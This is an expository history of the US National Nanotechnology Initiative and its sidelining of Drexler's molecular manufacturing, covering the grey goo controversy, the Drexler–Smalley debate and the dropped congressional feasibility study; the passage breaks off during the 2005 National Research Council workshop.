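# The National Nanotechnology Initiative and the Exclusion of Molecular Manufacturing

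## What did Drexler propose, and what did the National Nanotechnology Initiative fund instead?

The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) is the US programme, begun in 2000, that coordinates federal agencies' research on matter at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for a narrower and far more ambitious idea that he calls molecular manufacturing, in which computer-controlled machinery would build large products by putting reactive molecules in exact positions. The agencies instead funded nanoscale chemistry, physics and materials science, and within five years of the launch Drexler and his allies had little place in the field they had done much to publicise. Some writers on AI argue that AI researchers have since separated themselves in the same way from talk of existential risk, meaning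 the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Molecular manufacturing, step by step

In *Molecular engineering*, a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler (1981) proposed building small devices up from molecules, starting with new proteins that engineers would design and bacteria would produce. Chipmakers then handled atoms in bulk, so as their devices shrank, the graininess of matter caused irregularities. Living cells already build from individual molecules. The ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, assembles itself from more than fifty different protein molecules, even in a test tube.

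The obvious objection in 1981 was that nobody could predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler replied that designing a protein is easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because evolution has no reason to favour proteins that fold predictably, while a designer can choose ones that do. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. By 1988 he could point to a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch and that was far more stable than natural proteins of its size, even though the prediction problem was still unsolved.

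The next step was to build machines from such proteins. Cells already contain counterparts of an engineer's components. The bacterial flagellum has a rotary motor and a drive shaft, collagen carries tension like a cable, and certain single bonds between atoms can serve as bearings. Drexler argued that engineers could use parts like these to build a manipulator that holds a reactive group of atoms and moves it to a chosen spot. Ordinary chemistry relies on random thermal motion to bring molecules together in the right orientation. In Drexler's method, called mechanosynthesis, a machine would position the reactive group and so could target one bond in a large molecule by its location alone.

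Proteins need water and mild temperatures, which restricts the chemistry they can do. Drexler therefore proposed using protein machines to build a second generation of machines from compact, densely bonded structures. These could work at low pressure or extreme temperatures and handle molecular fragments too reactive to survive in water. The case for the second generation was weaker than for the first. Cells show that protein machines can exist, but Drexler had no natural example of their successors. He inferred that they were possible from what organic chemists could already synthesise, and challenged readers to name a principle that forbade them. He acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy, not mathematical proof.

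His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to the general public. The first chapter, in the edition published as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), opens by comparing coal with diamonds and sand with computer chips, cheap and precious things that differ in how their atoms are arranged. The book's central device is the assembler, a molecular machine that guides chemical reactions by holding and placing reactive molecules. Popular accounts described this as building anything at all "atom by atom". According to Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, Drexler has called that phrase a "technically inaccurate popularization" and told its staff that his concept does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object.

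Drexler made the engineering case in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that starts with the physics of thermal vibration, placement errors and friction, then covers bearings, gears and mechanical computers, and ends with a complete factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of replicating systems, outlines the factory. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism selects and orients them. Mill-like machines join them into small parts, and manipulator arms join small parts into larger ones, over ten stages in which bigger machines handle bigger pieces. The factory produces an object of about a kilogram and 20 centimetres across roughly once an hour.

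That rate depends on a scaling argument. Shrink a machine by some factor in every dimension, keeping its materials and the stress on them the same. The force a part can bear falls with its cross-section (length squared) and its mass falls with its volume (length cubed), so its possible acceleration rises in inverse proportion to its length. It also has less far to go. Put together, these leave its speed unchanged and its time per stroke proportional to its length:

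$$v \propto L^0, \qquad t \propto L, \qquad f = 1/t \propto 1/L$$

Shrinking a mechanical arm from a metre to a micrometre raises its rate from one stroke a second to a million. Each stroke moves a load proportional to the arm's mass, so output per kilogram of machinery also rises a millionfold. This is why Drexler called the technology "enormously productive" in a 2003 exchange that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces. But power per unit of volume rises by the same factor, and the machinery has to get rid of the heat. Drexler gave a chapter of *Nanosystems* to energy dissipation. The scaling law covers only how fast the arm can move, not whether the chemistry works at its tip.

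### Grey goo

Drexler himself warned of the dangers in *Engines of Creation*. A single assembler could make very little, but assemblers that copied themselves could multiply until there were enough to build large things. If the copying escaped control, the machines could consume the living world and leave only a mass of replicators, which he called grey goo. He thought the technology was coming in any case, and he hoped to avert the worst through regulation rather than by stopping the work.

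In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators, a message the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) set out for the press. The news item *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) said Drexler now "admits" this. It was less of a reversal than that word suggests, because the factory in *Nanosystems*, twelve years earlier, was already fixed machinery fed with prepared chemicals, although Drexler did expect such factories to make parts for more factories. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* he dismissed the grey goo scenario, which had been the best-known thing about nanotechnology for years, as an "obsolete distraction" from the serious concerns.

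### How the word changed hands

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for what scientists say and do to separate science from non-science. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) adds that scientists use it to protect the integrity of science and their own monopoly on defining what counts as science. The term doesn't imply that the scientists are wrong, since they may draw the boundary in the right place.

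Drexler and the NNI's supporters both traced nanotechnology to the physicist Richard Feynman. On 29 December 1959, Feynman gave an after-dinner talk in Pasadena, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", about writing, building and eventually arranging matter at the smallest scales. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005), a historian's account of the NNI's origins, treats the talk as a creation myth. Feynman never did any research that would count as nanoscience, and the word "nanotechnology" first appeared in 1974, when the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used it for precision machining. The talk was largely forgotten until Drexler's 1981 paper revived it, mainly as a contrast, since Feynman had imagined machines building smaller machines from the top down. Drexler later described nanotechnology as Feynman's vision, as did nearly everyone who sought funding for it.

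Drexler's version of nanotechnology reached Washington first. In June 1992 Senator Al Gore held a hearing on "New Technologies for a Sustainable World", and Drexler testified that controlling matter molecule by molecule could let industry make things in a way "cleaner and more efficient than anything we know today". Gore, who knew the Feynman talk, was enthusiastic, but many scientists and science writers were not. In 1991 a critic told *Science*, "You might as well call it nanoreligion." The chemist David Jones, reviewing a book about Drexler's circle, put nanotechnology in the "freak-show" of boundless technical optimism. One enthusiast's promise of immortality by 1995 did not help the field's reputation. Drexler's circle and its critics also differed in training. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a popular book that Drexler wrote with two colleagues, describes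 the subject as a merger of the molecular sciences and mechanical engineering, fields that "have been strangers".

The hostility was not uniform, however. Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to spread his ideas, and the chemist Richard Smalley gave keynote talks at its conferences in 1995 and 1997, as did the physicist Steven Chu in 1998.

The programme that Congress eventually funded came from inside the research establishment. Mihail Roco, a Romanian-born mechanical engineer, joined the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1990 and helped start a programme on making nanoparticles, worth about $3 million in 1991. In 1997 he and two colleagues ran a workshop comparing American work with work in Japan and Europe. From 1998 he chaired a working group of federal agencies, and on 11 March 1999 he spent two hours at the White House presenting a plan to spend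 about $500 million a year.

The timing favoured him, because economic competition had replaced the Cold War as the justification for spending on basic science. Japan's industry ministry had pledged some $225 million to nanotechnology in 1991. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that biomedical budgets were on course to double while those for physics, chemistry and engineering stayed flat, and that the NNI was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences again. On 21 January 2000 President Clinton announced the initiative at Caltech, where Feynman had taught, and quoted his question about arranging atoms one by one.

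### A definition by size

In the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), the plan that went to Congress that February, Roco's group described nanotechnology as, in essence, building large structures "atom by atom", with their molecules arranged in fundamentally new ways. Drexler might have written that. But the group also said that structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres behave differently from both single molecules and bulk material, and that nanotechnology concerns materials and systems with new or better properties because of their small size. The official definition that followed kept the size range but dropped the reference to working atom by atom. It defined nanotechnology as "understanding and control of matter at dimensions between approximately 1 and 100 nanometers", a range in which effects peculiar to that scale make new uses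 possible.

A chemist making catalyst particles 20 nanometres across could meet that definition without changing anything in the laboratory. The plan's examples include magnetic layers in disk drives, catalysts, drug delivery and plastics reinforced with nanoparticles, none of which needs a machine that places molecules. Drexler's gears and bearings would qualify too, so molecular manufacturing was eligible under the definition, but a programme could consist entirely of other qualifying work. The plan also listed making products "from the bottom-up", with less material and less pollution, among its possible breakthroughs. This is close to what Drexler had promised Gore.

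The size definition of nanotechnology was in use well before 2000, so officials did not invent it that year to keep Drexler out. Britain's National Physical Laboratory used one in a funding call in October 1987, a year after *Engines of Creation*, covering manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. The Foresight Institute was already complaining about this "broader, British meaning" in its newsletter in 1990. By 1998 Peterson was writing that "wannabes looking for funding" had taken the word "nanotechnology", and she expected her side to keep moving to new terms, among them "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing".

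The 2000 plan divided the money as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | Fiscal year 2000 | Request for 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 97 | 217 |
| Department of Defense | 70 | 110 |
| Department of Energy | 58 | 94 |
| National Institutes of Health | 32 | 36 |
| Department of Commerce | 8 | 18 |
| NASA | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 270 | 495 |

Congress approved about $465 million, and by 2004 the agencies were spending almost $1 billion a year. (These figures imply that US public funding rose closer to fourfold between 2000 and 2005, though Granqvist and Laurila repeat a claim that it rose tenfold.) A 2003 Act authorised another $3.7 billion over four years.

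All the money in the table belongs to individual agencies. The NNI coordinates them and sets common goals but has no grants of its own, so "exclusion" cannot mean that the NNI turned Drexler down. It can mean that no agency made molecular manufacturing a funded goal, that the agencies' reviewers did not support it, or that its advocates lost their places at the meetings where people defined the field. Granqvist and Laurila report that the Foresight community received no government funding. This could equally be because reviewers rejected good proposals, because they rejected weak ones, or because few proposals arrived.

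### Who pushed whom out, and why

Granqvist and Laurila, two Finnish management scholars, based their history on 16 interviews, 52 issues of the Foresight newsletter, 262 news items from *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and a sample of newspaper stories. They find three phases. From 1986 to the early 1990s, Drexler's circle, whom they call futurists, defined "nanotechnology" for the public while most scientists ignored it. During the 1990s, scientists adopted the word and much of the excitement around it to win political support. After 2000, once they had secured funding, scientists turned against the futurists.

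On their account, fear of a public backlash triggered that last phase. Europe had recently rejected genetically modified food, and in April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-replicating machines might help to wipe out humanity. "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe," the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that November. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, later became a bestseller. When the NNI held a large workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology in December 2003, no futurists were present.

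McCray tells much the same story but emphasizes different causes. He argues that the NNI succeeded because Roco and his allies fitted it to what post-Cold War politicians wanted and repackaged utopian promises in respectable form. He describes scientists working hard to separate their field from Drexler's ideas in the mid-1990s, before there was an initiative to protect, and he finds no direct evidence that Joy's article affected the congressional debate in the summer of 2000. The two accounts are compatible if one considers each decision separately. Fear of grey goo explains the sharper language after 2000 quite well, but not the size definition, which was thirteen years old by then, or the agencies' choice of chemistry and materials, which Roco had been preparing since the early 1990s. Drexler's own charge, that the NNI's leaders dropped the "Feynman vision" because public alarm "might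 interfere with research funding", is therefore at best half of the explanation.

The evidence is also biased. Granqvist and Laurila acknowledge that their interviewees were rationalising after the event and that everything in the Foresight newsletters reflects the futurists' interests.

The scientists had better reasons than embarrassment for distancing themselves from Drexler. By the mid-1990s they had experimental results, while he had calculations. The scanning tunnelling microscope had made single atoms visible, and two IBM researchers had used one to spell the company's name in 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface close to absolute zero. Chemists had discovered buckyballs and nanotubes, both new forms of carbon. Smalley would soon argue in public that Drexler's assembler was chemically impossible. Critics also complained, McCray writes, that people who promised marvels on Feynman's authority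 were squandering political and social capital that others had built up through laboratory work. The complaint is fair, but the scientists also borrowed from Drexler. Smalley acknowledged that Drexler's ideas had drawn him into the field, and a pioneering physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers chasing the big funding initiative had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler".

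## Did Smalley show that molecular assemblers are impossible?

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and then devoted his laboratory to carbon nanotubes. He was also a formidable lobbyist. *Richard E. Smalley*, a memoir by his colleagues Curl, Adams and Weisman (2021), describes his "single-minded effort" to win federal money for nanoscale research. He was the only academic whom the White House invited to watch President Bush sign the nanotechnology Act in December 2003 (the memoir puts this in 2001). He therefore had a programme to protect, as well as a chemist's authority, when he declared Drexler's assembler impossible.

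### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley put his case to the public in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a short article in the September 2001 *Scientific American*. He asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never." He began his argument by calculating that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place the 6 × 10²³ atoms in 12 grams of carbon. Assemblers would therefore matter only if they could copy themselves, so he aimed his objections at a self-copying robot.

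Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so an arm that inserts one atom has to control its neighbours as well. He estimated that an ordinary reaction involves five to 15 atoms in a space about a nanometre across. If each atom needs its own arm, the arms can't all fit, because they are made of atoms too. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem: an atom will bond to the arm that carries it, so the arm often can't release it in the right spot. He wrote that both problems were fundamental and that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". Finney (2001), who posted excerpts to an online mailing list, remarked that anyone familiar with Smalley's criticisms would find nothing new.

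Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal the same year. Two of them, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, set out the same case in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They denied that every atom needs its own arm. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip. If that proved too cramped, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods and the machine would only have to position them. Some reactions will fail because of stickiness, as Smalley described, but a factory needs only a useful set of reactions that work. The ribosome links amino acids in a programmed order without gripping each atom or sticking to its product.

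The ribosome shows that the size and stickiness of atoms are not a "fundamental" barrier to programmed assembly, because if they were, cells could not make proteins. It is much weaker evidence for the feasibility of Drexler's diamond machinery, because ribosomes work in water and make flexible chains. For anything stiffer, Freitas and Merkle had to rely on calculations and a few experiments with microscope tips. They were right that a proof of impossibility has to exclude every possible design, which Smalley had not attempted. One complete design would have proved feasibility, but Drexler had not produced one.

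### Drexler's open letters

In April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. He wrote that assemblers "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'", because he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, not manipulating individual atoms. His 1981 paper supports this claim.

Smalley promised an answer within weeks. When none had come by July, Drexler (2003) quoted Smalley's own statements back to him in *Toward closure*. In 1999 Smalley had told the Senate that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he had written that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers", and in March 2003 he told the president's science advisers that nanotechnology in its final form would assemble things atom by atom, "with molecular perfection". Drexler took this as a retraction. It need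 not have been one, since a chemist can expect to make molecules with every atom in place and still doubt that robot arms could place them. But Drexler also added to the confusion by defending "atom-by-atom control" in the same letter. He meant control over where each atom ends up, but he was repeating the wording that had invited the misreading.

### Wet or dry

On 1 December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published a four-part exchange between the two men. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Nanotechnology*. It opened with the April letter and ended with a response from Smalley.

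Smalley apologised for any offence and then extended his argument. Because a reactive molecule has several atoms to control, he argued, placing molecules would take even more fingers than placing atoms. He then turned to Drexler's remark that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", need no fingers. He agreed that an assembler using enzymes could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes need water and that a machine working in water cannot build anything that is unstable there. Living things, he said, for all their variety, make no crystals of silicon and no steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If the assembler worked without water, it would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", which he asked Drexler to describe.

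This was a stronger argument than the one about fingers, and Drexler had made half of it himself. In 1981 he gave the limits of proteins in water as his reason for wanting a second generation of machines. The dispute was over the other half, whether machines could build molecules without water.

Drexler answered with the nanofactory, a fixed, desktop-sized plant containing "no enzymes, no living cells, no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". It would use mechanosynthesis, in which chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site do the work of solvent and catalyst. The molecules' own bonds would hold their atoms, so the machine would need no extra fingers to control them. It would prevent most side reactions by keeping unwanted partners apart, and would hold the right pair in line, giving them a chance to react at every vibration, more than 10¹² times a second. For "suitably chosen reactants",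 he wrote, this would allow millions of operations a second with the reliability of a computer's switches.

He based the claim on transition-state theory, the standard account of reaction rates. To react, molecules must cross an energy barrier *E*, and they do so at a rate of roughly

$$k \approx \frac{k_B T}{h}\, e^{-E/k_B T}$$

where *T* is the temperature and $k_B$ and *h* are Boltzmann's and Planck's constants. At room temperature the first factor is about 6 × 10¹² per second. Suppose the machine allows a millionth of a second for each step and can tolerate one error in 10¹². The wanted reaction then needs a barrier below about 31 kilojoules per mole, and every unwanted reaction within reach needs one above about 108. Breaking a typical bond takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, so gaps of that size are plausible. But the formula does not guarantee one for any particular step, and a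 factory needs a whole repertoire of steps that pass. The words "suitably chosen" carry most of the weight.

### How many reactions would work?

Smalley attacked this gap in his final letter. He argued that an arm pushing two molecules together controls only a few directions of motion, while the reaction has to follow a path through many dimensions. Fifteen atoms, for example, have 45 coordinates, and a rigid arm sets at most six. He said that pushing would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the steps that work reliably to make "a very, very short list". For more control, he argued, the arm would need something like an enzyme at its tip, which would again require a liquid. He also claimed that Drexler, by not supplying a working strategy, had "implicitly" agreed that the idea could not work, but that does not follow.

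The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, doubts that Drexler's machines will prove practical, but he rejected Smalley's argument from many dimensions. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (MNT is molecular nanotechnology), a post on his blog Soft Machines, he argued that the same reasoning would make conventional chemistry impossible. Nothing external guides molecules through all those dimensions in an ordinary flask. The starting molecules sit in one energy valley and the products in another, and a single low pass usually connects the two. Fixing one of the molecules in place removes some of their freedom and should make the reaction easier. Experimenters had already joined two molecules with a microscope tip, although they worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero and had to inject electrons as well as push.

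Jones's reply doesn't refute the short list, because it applies only to reactions with a sensible starting point and a sensible product, and nobody knows how many of those a machine could use. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who later attempted mechanosynthesis in the laboratory, reached a similar conclusion. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he says that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", but he also thinks it a mistake to suppose that the method could make large objects from any material. Drexler had carefully chosen diamond capped with hydrogen as his example, since it is one of the few solids whose surface atoms stay where a designer wants them. Moriarty saw no reason to extend the scheme to nearly everything else, whereas Drexler had told Smalley that it would also work for metals and semiconductors. To find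 out how long the list is, someone has to try the reactions one by one, at a temperature where a factory could run, and count the failures.

### Jones's objections

Jones does not claim that *Nanosystems* breaks any physical law. He called it a carefully written book in which many vital components remain "black boxes" (*Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Soft Machines). Drexler had assured Smalley that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but Jones thought that hardly anyone had examined the details (*What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, 2011).

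He also challenged Drexler's appeal to biology. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, record a debate in Nottingham at which Jones agreed that cells prove molecular machines possible, but denied that they prove Drexler's kind possible. Drexler's gears follow Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration. For a protein in water, two more terms matter:

$$m\frac{dv}{dt} = F - \gamma v + \xi(t)$$

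Here −γ*v* is the drag of the water and ξ(*t*) the random kicks of its molecules. At this scale the left-hand side is close to zero, so drag and kicks determine the motion. Living things make use of the kicks. Muscle proteins, for example, change shape because water molecules collide with them. Drexler's stiff parts have to resist these collisions. John Storrs Hall, chief scientist of the simulation company Nanorex, replied that ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, has an electric motor and a drive shaft, and that evolution produced such mechanisms only at the nanoscale, where physics evidently favours them. Jones limited his point to warm, wet conditions, so it does not rule out rigid machines in a vacuum, but it does mean that living cells do not prove such machines are possible.

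In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* he turned his doubts into a research programme.

| Problem | Work Jones proposed |
|---|---|
| Small diamond parts may rearrange their surfaces into graphite-like carbon | Quantum-chemical calculations of the stability of particular parts |
| Heat makes the parts and their mountings flex, which spoils close fits | Simulations of a fairly complex machine at working temperature |
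| Friction may exceed Drexler's estimates, and the heat would make parts less stable | Simulations of driven machines, informed by recent work on nanoscale friction |
| Drexler's electric motor exists only in outline | A design that specifies every atom, and tests of it |
| The factory must take in raw materials but keep out water and oxygen | A molecular design for a rigid valve or pump that can do both |
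| Nobody knows how to get from present tools to the first machine | Experiments with scanning probe microscopes, and a concrete plan for moving from soft machines to hard ones |

Much of this is calculation, which can eliminate bad designs cheaply, but Jones complained that simulation had dominated the field for too long and that researchers needed to check their models against experiment. Smalley's verdict, if correct, would have justified no funding, whereas Jones said in the discussion below the post that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal for molecular manufacturing, he would reject it, award $2 million for these preliminary studies and invite the applicants back in two years.

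Jones also denied that politics had prevented the idea from being funded. Few scientists had applied for grants, he wrote, because few thought it had "the remotest chance of working". In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he still blamed slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, though he suspected that the competitiveness and specialisation of American research worked against grand visions. He found it "completely unclear" how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, but could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. His explanation is harder to separate from Drexler's complaint that a "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility had held back American work than either man suggests, because a chemist who had read Smalley and believed him would not have applied for a grant either.

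### Fear and reassurance

Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, threatened the field's research as well as its reputation, because Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a way nuclear weapons were not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could use the technologies without rare materials.

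Smalley's language hardened over the following year. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley comments on runaway replicators* reports that he told a radio audience that August that out-of-control robots were, "at the moment", a silly concern. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* excerpts a later federal report on the social implications of nanotechnology, in which he called them "an impossible, childish fantasy". The Foresight Institute maintained that he was trying to protect government funding. He was certainly concerned about funding, but he had not invented his objection to protect it. In Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, an interview from November 1997, a scientist who is almost certainly Smalley already mentions fat fingers and sticky fingers as problems he often discusses. Alarm over Joy's essay might explain why he dropped "at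 the moment".

Smalley ended the 2003 exchange by describing a talk he gave to about 700 school students near Houston. Hundreds of them had written essays beforehand on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he read the best 30. Almost half of those 30 writers assumed that self-copying nanobots could exist, and most feared what the machines would do to their future. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. But 30 selected essays don't show what students in general believed, and the writers could as easily have gotten the idea from Crichton's *Prey*. Their fear also has no bearing on whether an assembler would work.

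Drexler had warned in April that trying to calm the public with "false claims of impossibility" would fail and expose researchers to a backlash. That prediction depends on someone showing the claims to be false, and nobody has built an assembler. He thought the potential for abuse required vigorous research by the United States and its allies rather than restraint, and told Smalley that neglecting molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

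In their 2004 paper, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanofactory could build more nanofactories without any part of it being able to move about, live off natural materials or mutate. Engineers would have little reason to build a free-roaming replicator and would find it very hard, so governments could ban such machines without giving up molecular manufacturing. Unlike Smalley's reassurance, this one holds even if the technology works. It does not cover someone who builds a replicator on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler thought an arms race in more conventional weapons was the greater danger.

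### Two readings of the exchange

Many readers thought Drexler made the stronger case. By Merkle's count in Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, five of the eight letters that the magazine later printed supported molecular manufacturing and one clearly opposed it. Merkle was not neutral, but Soft Machines reports that an overwhelming majority of students in a University of Pennsylvania class also sided with Drexler.

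Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, doubt that there were two sides until the magazine created them. They call such publications "para-scientific media", meaning outlets that stay close to scientific journals but also seek other audiences. On their account, Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine for boundary work, while its staff used them to turn "an ambiguous set of uncertainties" into a contest. The letters partly support this account. Both men agreed that fingers would fail and that enzymes do precise chemistry, and Drexler proposed starting with self-assembly in solution. But the format sharpened a quarrel that already existed, since Smalley had written "never" two years earlier and Drexler had posted his charge of misrepresentation before the magazine took it up.

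In 2004 the philosopher Otávio Bueno attributed the dispute to incommensurability, in which rivals differ so much over goals, methods and concepts that they talk past each other. Smalley asked which chemistry would work without water, and Drexler told him that his questions "reach beyond chemistry to systems engineering". Smalley replied that Drexler had "walked out of the room" where they were to discuss real chemistry. Bueno's account fits the final letters well, but the gap could be bridged. In the comments on Soft Machines, Jones set Phoenix an assignment, to calculate the stress in a badly fitting molecular bearing. Phoenix replied with figures from *Nanosystems*, and Jones faulted him for not reaching the final answer. They still disagreed, but now about the size of a force between two surfaces.

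## What did Congress ask about molecular manufacturing, and what did the National Research Council answer?

While Drexler and Smalley were arguing in 2003, Congress was writing the NNI into law, and for about six months the bill included a study of the question that divided them. *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the House Committee on Science's report on the bill, describes how the study was added. Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were among the committee's witnesses in April. On 1 May Representative David Wu proposed a study of whether manufacture at the molecular scale was technically feasible, and Representative Brad Sherman proposed another on safety. The committee accepted both proposals by voice vote. Six days later the House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's page on it, which has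 the same title as the committee's report.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), as it came out of committee, differs on this point from the law President Bush signed on 3 December, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the study | "Study on molecular manufacturing" | "Study on molecular self-assembly" |
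| What to determine | The feasibility of making materials and devices at the molecular scale | The feasibility of molecular self-assembly for making materials and devices at the molecular scale |
| Further tasks | Describe the current technology, the main barriers and the relevant research; seek a consensus on feasibility; if feasible, give a timetable and a research agenda | None |
| Safety study | Covers self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development" | Covers self-replicating machines and their release, but not molecular manufacturing |

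In self-assembly, molecules form ordered structures by moving randomly and binding together. Nobody doubted that it worked, and manufacturers were already using it every day to make semi-permeable membranes and medical sensors. *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Rawstern, 2003) collects remarks from several commentators, including the science writer Philip Ball, who wrote that the feasibility of self-assembly was "demonstrably beyond question" and that he could not tell what the study was for. Paul Holister, who edited a nanotechnology newsletter, compared the study to one of whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. He also thought it absurd that Congress wanted advice on what to do if self-replicating machines escaped but would not ask whether anyone could build molecular machinery.

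### Who wanted the change

Holister at first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers. He changed his mind when people close to the bill told him the wording was deliberate.

The best evidence comes from the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies. In Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004), the columnist Howard Lovy reported a conversation with Nathan Tinker, the Alliance's executive vice president. Tinker said that in autumn 2003 Alliance leaders had told the staff of Senator John McCain, who reported the Senate's version of the bill from committee, that the House study was a problem. The leaders wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with a demonstrable market within about 15 years. Tinker had heard the study would cost $5 million and asked, "what more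 would we know afterwards?" He expected it to produce a compilation of Drexler's writings and the proceedings of Foresight conferences, "a lot of information about things that haven't been done."

Mark Modzelewski, the Alliance's executive director, was less measured. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as telling *US News & World Report* that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He said the new study might touch on molecular manufacturing, but "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it." The Alliance's newsletter noted with satisfaction that the final bill, unlike earlier drafts, contained no elaborate study of Drexler's ideas. Yet Modzelewski mocked bloggers for their "elaborate fantasy" that a "devious cabal" had removed it. In The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society,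 Adam Keiper contrasted this denial with Tinker's account. Modzelewski later softened, and in *NanoBusiness Alliance more favorable to MNT*, Clark reported him saying that people should look at Foresight's guidelines.

The Alliance asked for the change and welcomed it. It is less certain that the Alliance caused the change, because the only account of the meeting is Tinker's. Semiconductor Digest's *Senate approves nanotech bill; next stops* (2003) reported that the Senate passed a text it had negotiated with the House Science Committee. That committee had approved the study in May, so it must have agreed to drop the study by November. Government Executive's *New science bill resolves key House, Senate disputes* (2003) reported that the Alliance was also lobbying that summer for a clearinghouse for commercial information and a study of the size of the nanotechnology market.

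The cost can hardly have been the reason, since $5 million is less than 0.15 per cent of the $3.7 billion the Act authorised. Tinker's doubt about what a study could discover was more serious.

Members of Congress still talked as if they were funding Drexler's technology. On 20 November, two days after the study was dropped from the Senate's text, Representative Michael Burgess told the House that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Keiper concluded that politicians thought they were funding Drexler's vision and didn't know that the money went elsewhere. That is possible, but officials had used much the same language when they asked Congress for the NNI's first budget, so a legislator could have learned it without having heard of Drexler.

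### The workshop of February 2005

The Act gave the job to the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, which appointed a committee of outside experts. *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* (Keiper, 2005) describes the first day of the committee's public workshop in Washington. Keiper was not neutral, because he had called for Congress to restore the original study, but his account is detailed, and the press largely ignored the meeting.

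Clayton Teague, who directed the NNI's coordination office, and Celia Merzbacher, of the White House science office, spoke first. Keiper thought they were mainly warning the committee to keep to a few subjects useful to the NNI and leave the more distant possibilities alone. The committee members refused. One said that the key question was whether some form of molecular manufacturing would "revolutionize how we make things". Alan Goldstein of Alfred University said that if the committee did not look into it, "we can all go home!" Peter Diamandis, who founded the X Prize for private spaceflight and was an adviser to the Foresight Institute, argued hardest for a broad study.

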